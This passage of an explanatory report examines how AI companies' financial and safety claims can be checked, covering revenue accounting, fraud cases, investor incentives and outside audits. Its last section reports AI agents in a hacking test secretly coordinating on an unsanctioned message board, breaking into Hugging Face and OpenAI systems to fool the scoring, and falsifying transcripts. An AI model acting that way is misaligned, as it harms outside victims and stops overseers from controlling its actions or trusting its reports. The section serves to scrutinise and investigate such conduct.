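Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models to their cloud customers and keep part of the price. According to Albergotti, when a customer pays $1 this way, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue (gross accounting), while OpenAI counts only the 20 cents that reach it (net accounting).

Under accounting rules, a seller that controls the service before the customer receives it is the "principal" and reports the full price as revenue, while a seller that only arranges the sale is an "agent" and reports its share. The signs of control include responsibility for delivering the service and freedom to set its price. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, accounting professor Francine McKenna said that two companies with the same business model could reach different conclusions about which role they play.

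The choice between gross and net accounting does not change profit. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and the AI company spends $60 on computing. The AI company has revenue of $100 and costs of $80 under gross accounting, or revenue of $80 and costs of $60 under net accounting, and its profit is $20 either way. Gross accounting makes the company look larger but less profitable per dollar of sales. The larger revenue figure matters to investors who value fast-growing companies at a multiple of their revenue.

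OpenAI reports some revenue gross and some net. It pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reports the amount before this deduction, according to The Decoder. When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, Azure, OpenAI counts only its own share. The different treatment may be justified because Microsoft deals with the customer in Azure sales.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's run rate was about $8 billion too high because of how it counted cloud sales (Nusca, 2026, *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections*). She wrote that Anthropic used "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*). The disputed amount was about 27% of the $30 billion run rate Anthropic had just announced. In September, a person familiar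 with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net accounting would lower its revenue by only 6% to 10%.

The S-1 supports the lower estimate. Anthropic records the cloud companies' cuts as sales and marketing costs, according to The Decoder. Franzen reported that Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026. That total was about 19% of its revenue, so the cuts could not have reached 27% unless Anthropic recorded some of them elsewhere in its accounts.

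A reduction of 6% to 10% fits the filing better. According to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three cloud marketplaces. A 6% to 10% reduction would mean that the cloud companies keep at most 15 to 25 cents of each dollar they collect for Claude, while an $8 billion reduction would mean they keep around 65 cents. The exact effect is unknown because the Axios source may have wanted to help Anthropic and the company has not published the shares the cloud companies keep.

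Days before the press reported the memo, Albergotti also mentioned a discrepancy of up to $8 billion, but that was the amount OpenAI would add to its own run rate if it counted cloud sales gross. It does not support Dresser's claim about Anthropic. Dresser's estimate was probably much too high, though this does not show she knew it.

*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's S-1 uses gross accounting for cloud sales. Anthropic's auditor approved annual accounts prepared this way, and the SEC let the filing take effect, so the method is very likely permissible. But anyone comparing Anthropic with OpenAI has to adjust for it. Axios calculated that the adjustment would leave Anthropic $19 billion to $21 billion ahead at the run rates current in September, which were $65 billion for Anthropic and just over $40 billion for OpenAI.

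### How much did OpenAI lose in 2025?

OpenAI has not published its accounts. In June 2026, Zitron obtained the company's audited financial statements for 2024 and 2025 and reported the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The *Financial Times* independently verified the documents. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, and costs rose from $12.48 billion to $34 billion.

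Three figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss have circulated: $38.5 billion, $20.9 billion and about $8 billion. The first two come from the same income statement, which also contains a loss of $60.35 billion. The table shows how they connect. Its amount for other items is the difference between the figures that Zitron reported.

| OpenAI in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Costs and expenses | −34.0 |
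| **Operating loss** | **−20.92** |
| Change in value of convertible interests and warrants | −41.55 |
| Other items, including interest | +2.12 |
| **Net loss** | **−60.35** |
| Part of the loss assigned to other owners | +21.82 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **−38.53** |

OpenAI spent $20.9 billion more on running and developing its business than it earned. This operating loss is the best of these figures for judging whether revenue covers the costs of the business.

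The $41.55 billion item involved no cash. Some investors held rights that they could turn into shares. Those rights became more valuable as OpenAI did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company, so a rising valuation can produce a huge reported loss.

The $38.5 billion loss excludes the part of OpenAI's total loss that it assigned to outside investors in businesses included in its accounts. Zitron wrote that the meaning of a similar deduction for 2024 was unclear. Such deductions are normal in group accounts, but outsiders would need the notes to the statements to check how OpenAI calculated them.

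The figure of about $8 billion that the press reported in early 2026 is OpenAI's cash burn, which is the cash it spent minus the cash it took in, excluding money from investors. It is smaller than the operating loss because some costs, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash, and a company can pay other bills later; OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. Cash burn shows how long a company's money will last, but it understates what the business costs.

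All three figures can be accurate, but quoting one without saying what it measures can mislead. A company that told investors it had "lost $8 billion" would leave out most of the cost of running its business, and a critic who said it had spent $38.5 billion would be counting a change in valuation as spending.

Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was reluctant to judge leaked figures she had not seen, and expected final versions in a public filing. Although the newspaper's check makes a forgery very unlikely, her caution is reasonable because readers have only the lines Zitron chose to publish, without the auditor's notes.

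Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but its operating loss was $1.3 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly traced $94.3 billion of the net loss to convertible notes and similar contracts. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

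Mowshowitz called Anthropic profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Franzen reported that the company attributed part of the improvement in cash flow to when customers paid it and when it paid suppliers. Under standard accounting, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in those six months. It also presented an "adjusted" operating profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes employees' share-based pay and non-cash donations. Share-based pay still costs shareholders, because it gives employees part of the company.

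Future profits may be harder to compare with past ones. Strauss and O'Reilly noted that Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the cost as capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and treats these leases more like investments, spreading the cost over time. Its reported profit could therefore change even if its sales and payments stayed the same.

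### Suppliers and customers that are also investors

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, resell its models and supply its computing power, as Rijo reported. Anthropic has committed to pay them and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI, which paid it $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of OpenAI's costs. Chip suppliers planned to buy about $26 billion of shares in Anthropic's public offering, according to Parekh.

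Critics call some deals between AI companies and their suppliers circular because the money can return to where it started. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, and the AI company receives real chips. This need not be dishonest, but the sales are not evidence that anyone outside the deal wanted to pay for the chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

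Suppliers can also reward AI companies for buying from them. In October 2025, the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depended partly on how many chips OpenAI bought. The Information reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was making billions by promising to buy from suppliers, including the chip maker Cerebras. These gains depend on the supplier's share price, so they are weak evidence of how well OpenAI's own products sell.

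An AI company's revenue can also come partly from its own investors. In 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million. If OpenAI recorded all of this as revenue, these two large investors supplied about 9% of its revenue that year. That share is too small to explain OpenAI's growth, but large enough that a buyer of its shares would want to know about it.

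US accounting rules require a company to describe material deals with related parties, including the amounts, in the notes to its accounts. Related parties include anyone who owns more than 10% of the voting shares or can significantly influence how the company is run. In a registration statement, the company must also describe deals worth more than $120,000 with directors, top executives and holders of more than 5% of any class of voting shares. It must file contracts on which its business substantially depends and disclose whether any single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue.

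A test based on voting shares can miss a large investor. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to its S-1. The accounting rule on significant influence may still cover deals with them, but the company and its auditor have to judge whether it does.

Companies normally report promises to buy future services separately from their debt, because the supplier has not delivered anything yet. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) described about $665 billion of OpenAI's purchase commitments as "hiding off the books", but leaving them off the balance sheet is not evidence of deception. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in its amended filing. An investor who looked only at either company's debt would greatly underestimate what it may have to pay.

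Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, wanted the SEC to demand more information about Anthropic's relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft before its offering. As of the first amendment to its filing, Anthropic had not disclosed how much it paid each company or earned through each, and had not filed its computing contracts with them. Strauss and O'Reilly also asked for the volume of text that Anthropic's models process for customers, with the revenue and cost per unit, much as oil producers must report barrels and prices. SEC rules already cover the contracts, but no rule requires the volume figures. The SEC staff's letters may show whether they asked Anthropic for either.

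## Do investors uncover false claims by AI companies?

Investors can lose everything they put into a company that lies to them, so they have good reason to check its claims. They can also ask for confidential records before they invest, which reporters and most outside evaluators cannot. But in the best-documented cases of alleged deception about AI, investors usually found out after they had invested, and often from someone else. None of these companies was a frontier developer, and all were far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

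### Private funding rounds

Investors in a private company first carry out due diligence, in which they question managers, read contracts and accounts, try the product and call customers. The company normally gives written assurances about its business in the purchase agreement, and investors can sue if these are false. Large investors also negotiate information rights, which usually entitle them to regular accounts and sometimes come with a board seat. These rights mostly cover financial information, so an investor who wants to see a model's safety tests has to ask for them separately.

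Nate, a New York start-up, had an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any shopping website. The SEC (2025) alleged in a complaint that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million by lying about this technology. At the time of the first funding round, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed virtually all the orders by hand. Nate's backers included established venture capital firms such as Coatue and Forerunner Ventures, according to Slashdot's *Fintech Founder Charged With Fraud*.

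At least one fund asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved, after its employee bought something through the app. According to the SEC, he replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate. The fund invested $4 million in 2020 and another $5.4 million in 2021.

The SEC alleged that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he also hid the automation rate, which was effectively zero, by restricting access to the internal dashboard that displayed it. He allegedly told staff that the figures were a trade secret.

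Investors could have insisted on seeing the dashboard. After the app opened to the public in July 2020, they could also have placed orders under a name the company wouldn't recognize and compared the times with the 10-second average Saniger had claimed to one fund. Google's venture capital arm decided not to invest in Theranos after a similar unannounced check.

In June 2022, an article in The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The company could not complete its next funding round and dissolved in January 2023, leaving investors with almost nothing. Saniger pleaded not guilty to criminal charges (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). In *The First Real Test*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel described his case as the first about AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement. Both the criminal case and the SEC's lawsuit were still at an early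 stage in mid-2026.

Builder.ai, a British start-up, promised to make building a customised app as easy as ordering a pizza. It raised more than $500 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, according to *Builder.ai faced US probe before company collapsed, reports say* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2025). According to Daily Sabah's *How Microsoft-backed Builder.ai, once valued at $1.5B, collapsed*, the *Wall Street Journal* had raised concerns in 2019, and a former executive had sued the company, accusing it of misleading investors. Despite these public warnings, Builder.ai raised $250 million in 2023.

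Investors helped uncover Builder.ai's revenue problem, but only after they had taken charge of the company. In early 2025, the venture capital firm Jungle Ventures installed one of its executives as chief executive and brought in an independent auditor, according to DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping*. The audit put 2024 revenue at about $50 million. Daily Sabah, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company had exaggerated its forecast for that year by 300%, which would put the forecast at about $200 million.

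The lower figure helped prompt the lenders to seize most of Builder.ai's cash, according to The Edge Singapore, and the company collapsed in May 2025. Nicol-Schwarz cited a *Financial Times* report that customers had left some recorded sales unpaid for long periods. Investors might have noticed the unpaid sales much earlier if they had compared reported sales with cash received.

Whether Builder.ai committed fraud is legally unresolved. Bloomberg reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe, had billed each other for similar amounts to inflate sales. VerSe's co-founder called the allegation "baseless and false", according to Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings*. American prosecutors demanded customer lists and accounting policies from Builder.ai before it failed. By April 2026, its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, was facing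 fraud allegations in India, according to *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India* (Coyle and Rubenfeld, 2026).

### Underwriters

When a company goes public, the banks that sell its shares investigate it. They question managers, call customers and collect letters from the company's auditors and lawyers, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. However, the banks earn their fee only if the sale goes ahead, and the fee is usually a percentage of the money raised. Their findings stay private, so outsiders rarely learn which claims the banks required a company to remove.

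When the advertising company Kubient went public, underwriters did not stop it from stating in its offering documents that its AI software had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. According to Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that Kubient had analysed "no actual data" to support this claim. The former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

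Going public can still lead a company to disclose facts it would keep to itself if it were private. Anthropic estimated in its S-1 that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who had broken its usage policy or terms (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn*). That amounts to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may only have used Claude from a country where Anthropic does not sell it, so the figure does not measure dangerous use. But it matters to anyone who relies on Anthropic's rules about who may use its models. The 22 banks in the offering may have pressed for the disclosure, or Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted it to limit the risk of lawsuits.

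### Short sellers, analysts and lawsuits

The short seller Hindenburg Research exposed the largest alleged fraud in this group. iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software, went public in April 2024 by merging with a listed shell company, which usually involves less underwriter scrutiny than an ordinary offering. Four months later, Hindenburg claimed in a report that most of the company's revenue did not exist. The shares fell 54%, and the SEC and the Justice Department began investigations, according to CFO Dive.

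In April 2026, prosecutors unsealed charges alleging that the former chief executive and finance chief had fabricated at least 90% of the company's $421 million revenue for 2023, according to Carrier Management (2026). The two allegedly wrote sham contracts and sent investors' and lenders' money to supposed customers, who sent it back as payment. The company, whose market value had peaked at $1.5 billion, filed for bankruptcy in December 2024. The charges are unproven. Hindenburg raised its suspicions about 20 months before prosecutors unsealed the charges.

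The short seller Hindenburg has since closed. Other short sellers could not bet against Anthropic until it went public, and they still cannot bet directly against OpenAI.

Analysts had also had little time to examine Anthropic by early December. Analysts at an offering's underwriters customarily wait 25 days before publishing their views, and their employers have an interest in the offering's success, as Enron's banks did. Independent analysts can publish earlier but depend on what the company discloses. Before the S-1 came out, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and estimated that the filing could change the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range in its scorecard. Its open questions included whether the founders would keep control.

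Shareholders filed 16 class actions related to AI in 2025, up from 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023, according to Cornerstone Research figures cited by Quinn Emanuel. These suits usually follow a public disclosure. In June 2025, for example, shareholders sued Apple, alleging that it had overstated how soon new AI features for Siri would be ready. Apple had announced a delay three months earlier.

Investors' lawyers can uncover much more once a judge lets a case proceed, because they can then demand internal documents. A 1995 law generally bars them from doing so earlier, to discourage baseless suits. Until then, they have to build their case from public statements, news reports and accounts from former employees. Most suits that proceed end in settlements, so the documents often remain private.

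Shareholder proposals are a weaker tool. They usually ask a company to publish its own report rather than allow an independent check, and the vote is rarely binding. The founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of their companies' votes, and Dina reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a company they own. Other shareholders at these companies cannot pass a proposal that the founders oppose.

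### The SEC's "AI washing" cases

The SEC has used the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about using AI. Its early cases were against small companies whose claims its staff could test with fairly simple questions. The investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions settled with the agency in 2024, and Presto Automation, which sold ordering systems to restaurants, settled in January 2025. None admitted the SEC's findings about its claims.

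| Company | Claim | What the SEC found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI used clients' data to choose investments | Delphia did not have this capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto | Its own AI removed the need for human order-takers | Humans had to help with the vast majority of orders | Order to stop, no financial penalty |

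Delphia and Global Predictions made their claims mainly to clients, and the SEC (2024) did not say how much money those claims attracted. According to PLANADVISER, SEC examiners noticed the problem at Delphia in 2021, but the company did not adequately correct its disclosures until 2023. The SEC can carry out routine examinations of registered advisers without waiting for a complaint, but it has no comparable programme for AI developers.

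Presto's shares traded on Nasdaq until September 2024, so its claims reached ordinary investors. It had advertised that its system took more than 95% of orders without human help. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* reported that the company's later filings showed that people helped with about 70% of orders. The SEC (2025) found that Presto had earlier failed to disclose that another company owned and operated the speech recognition in all its installed units. Presto's correction was public, but investors had to compare its filings with its advertising to see how much its claims had changed.

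The SEC may now be looking at larger companies. Its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Reuters did not name any company, so the remark is not evidence of wrongdoing by a frontier developer.

### Investors who are also suppliers

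Some of the largest investors in frontier AI companies also sell to them. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. According to InterCapital, Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on computing from Amazon, another of its investors.

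Cloud companies that invest in AI developers can check some claims better than any other investor. Amazon bills its cloud customers for Claude, so it knows how much they pay. Microsoft has similar information about the OpenAI models it sells. A cloud company can also see whether a developer's use of computing is growing as fast as its public statements suggest, but this would not show how safe the models are.

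Investors that also supply an AI company have less reason than others to publicise a problem. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company and receives $30 billion in orders, earning a 40% profit of $12 billion. It makes a net gain even if its stake becomes worthless, provided the AI company pays its bills. If it exposed a false claim, it could lose both the investment and future orders. Other investors may still take its involvement as proof that an expert has examined the company.

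Suppliers can lose money too. When Builder.ai failed, it owed Amazon $85 million and Microsoft $30 million for cloud services, according to TechSpot. The risk of unpaid bills gives suppliers some reason to examine a customer's finances, but a supplier that finds a problem can protect itself by demanding earlier payment, without telling anyone what it found.

Google and Microsoft also compete with the developers they fund, which might make them quicker to notice a rival's weaknesses. But their criticism would not necessarily be reliable. OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's cloud revenue almost certainly overstated the problem, and a competitor that also owned shares in the company it criticized would have even more mixed motives.

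Investors without a supply contract may, like Theranos's investors, fear losing their place in a popular funding round if they ask awkward questions. In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its funding round not to back five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that can set such terms can probably also refuse to show investors its internal safety tests. That would change only if most investors refused to invest without seeing the results, and each would be tempted to invest anyway.

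Investors do not always side with the people raising concerns. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, several major investors pressed for his return.

### Did Anthropic's warnings put buyers off?

In its S-1, Anthropic gave prospective shareholders unusually severe warnings, including that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company shared this concern. It also warned that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure whether they behaved as intended "may decline as a result". Risks took up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

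Demand was still strong. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but sold 980 million at $83 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The sale raised $81 billion, compared with at most $64 billion under the original plan. The underwriters then bought another 147 million shares under an option, bringing the total to $93.5 billion (overfeed.news, 2026, *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering*). Anthropic's suppliers also bought $26 billion of shares at the same price in a separate sale planned beforehand.

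The sceptics Krudy quoted had ordinary financial objections. Will Hobbs, an investment manager, thought the price was too high given doubts about Anthropic's competitive position and the size of its market. The investor Ken Fisher advised waiting, because buyers can often get a better price long after a company goes public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. If some did, other investors valued the shares highly enough to offset it.

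This does not prove that the warnings had no effect, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without them. The warnings also contained little that was new. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounted that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that frontier companies were "gambling with our lives". Investors who cared had probably taken such views into account before the S-1 appeared.

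A high share price also doesn't mean that investors think an AI company's models are safe, because share prices are a poor measure of existential risk. Suppose a share in Anthropic would be worth $100 if nothing went wrong. If there is a 10% chance that lawsuits over an accident will bankrupt Anthropic alone, an investor should pay only about $90, because the money would be safer elsewhere. But if there is instead a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, the investor's other assets would be worthless in that case too. Avoiding Anthropic's shares would give no protection, so a purely self-interested investor has little reason to pay less for them.

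Warnings also protect the company that issues them, since shareholders can't easily complain later that it hid a danger it had described, but this protection has limits. In 2018, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had found a flaw exposing users' data on its social network and had not disclosed it. Shareholders sued Google's parent, Alphabet, and an appeals court let the case proceed in 2021, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it knows the risk has materialised. Alphabet settled for $350 million without admitting wrongdoing. An AI company might face a similar claim if it warned that its models "could" escape its control while hiding a serious escape that had already happened.

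### Harm to other people

Investors care about false safety claims mainly when the truth would lower the value of their shares. Suppose a fund owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company whose model causes $50 billion of damage to strangers. The fund cannot normally lose more than its $1 billion, and it may lose much less if courts do not hold the company responsible. If releasing the model early would double the value of the shares, the fund might welcome a risk that those strangers would reject. Strong liability laws would give investors more reason to care about harm to others, but only up to the amount the company could pay.

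Insurers could have a stronger incentive to examine safety, because they would pay for some of the damage to others. Some evidence suggests that they do this for ordinary AI products. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun to cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools through Armilla, a company that first assesses the model's performance. Such an assessment is far from a test of whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. The *Financial Times* also reported in late 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, which would remove their financial reason to check whether companies had described the excluded risks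 honestly.

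## Can outside evaluators verify AI companies' safety claims?

Outside evaluators are organisations, independent of the developer, that test AI models or examine incidents. They study safety directly, whereas investors and insurers examine it mainly where it affects their own money. Two of the most active evaluators are METR, a nonprofit research group in California, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In 2026 both investigated attacks that AI models had made on real people and companies during tests.

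Outside evaluation covers four different jobs, each of which needs different access.

| Job | What it can establish | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What the model can do, and how it behaved in the tests | The model, ideally with its safeguards off and its reasoning visible |
| Reviewing a safety report | Whether the company's conclusions follow from the evidence it cites | The unredacted report, plus the underlying data if the reviewer is to check the evidence |
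| Investigating an incident | What a model did on one occasion, and why | Complete records, the models involved, staff, training data |
| Auditing the organisation | Whether the company's practices match its claims | All of the above, plus internal models and records of decisions and computing use |

Testers can prove that a model is able to do something, such as write a working cyberattack, by getting it to do it. Showing that models will behave well is much harder, because testers have to establish whether the models will misbehave "when they have opportunities to do so", as AISI wrote. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. Even if the tests resembled real use perfectly, a model that performs ten million tasks a day could still misbehave up to about 30,000 times a day.

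Reviewing a company's report is quicker but shallower. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR what Anthropic had written about the danger of its models acting against people's intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". A review like this can catch a bad argument, but not a false figure or a missing result. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

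For a thorough incident investigation, METR wants to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. It would also like experiments that leave out parts of the training data to find which part caused the problem.

### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes auditing whole companies. Auditors would verify a developer's claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse of models, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction.

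The group wants auditors to examine the company as a whole because an accurate finding about one part can mislead. Developers run many versions of their models, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly conclude that the flagship chatbot is well controlled without ever seeing a riskier model that only employees use. A finding can also go out of date within days if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

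Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Typical length and access | Could detect | Could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
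| 2, moderate | Months; some access to models' inner workings, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment or sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models, staff and internal safety messages, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; material misrepresentation; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
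| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The important step for detecting lies is from level 2 to level 3. A level 2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks whether it followed its own release rules, but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice. They expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and level 3 possibly in early 2027 if large investments began soon. On that timetable, no AI company has yet had an audit that could reliably expose a determined fraud.

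The group very roughly estimates that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than $7 million an hour, so the largest developers could easily afford any of them. The bigger obstacles are the shortage of people with the skills and the risk that valuable or dangerous information will leak when a developer opens its systems to auditors. The paper suggests that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as advisers do in some corporate mergers.

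Its proposals on independence borrow from financial auditing:

- Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company they audit, and people who move between developers and audit firms should observe a cooling-off period.
- No client should provide a large share of an audit firm's income. Other professions set the limit at 10% or 15% of fees, which may be impractical with so few frontier developers.
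- Auditors should choose their own methods and be free to widen their inquiry. The company may correct factual errors, with its objections on the record.
- If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

The way auditors are paid is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues say that fees must not depend on the result, but they acknowledge that an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company. At level 3, they would require someone other than the company to pay, as in the Gujarat pollution trial. For the lower levels, they call for urgent research into alternatives.

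### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave a series of hacking exercises to tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own. Some of them broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The outside evaluator METR became involved only on 29 July, when it agreed terms with OpenAI, so it could not have discovered the break-in.

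In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

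OpenAI said in July that its models broke in to get the answers to the test they were taking. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. Many of the agents were given exercises that were accidentally impossible, and the agents knew it, so legitimate answers would not have helped them. METR corrected OpenAI's public account of the motive, but it inferred that motive from the agents' written reasoning, which may not be a faithful record.

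METR also improved the evidence. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps in this selection, OpenAI provided a much broader set of 1,196. The researchers then picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check could not detect activity missing from both the board messages and the transcripts, and OpenAI supplied both.

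The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR thinks a thorough investigation needs much more access than this.

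Three people could not read so many long transcripts in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. It made errors that they sometimes took a long time to notice. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR acknowledged it could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to see.

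OpenAI limited what METR examined. It set the dates, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. METR did not investigate the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, whose adequacy is at issue in California's lawsuit over the attack.

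OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed METR to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR marked these cuts and stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they know where to be cautious, which they would not if the cuts were unmarked.

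METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It disclosed in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Only a right of access that a company cannot withdraw would remove this pressure, so a fixed fee from a central fund would not solve the problem.

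OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August, but METR had not seen it in advance and did not verify it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

### Anthropic corrects its own account

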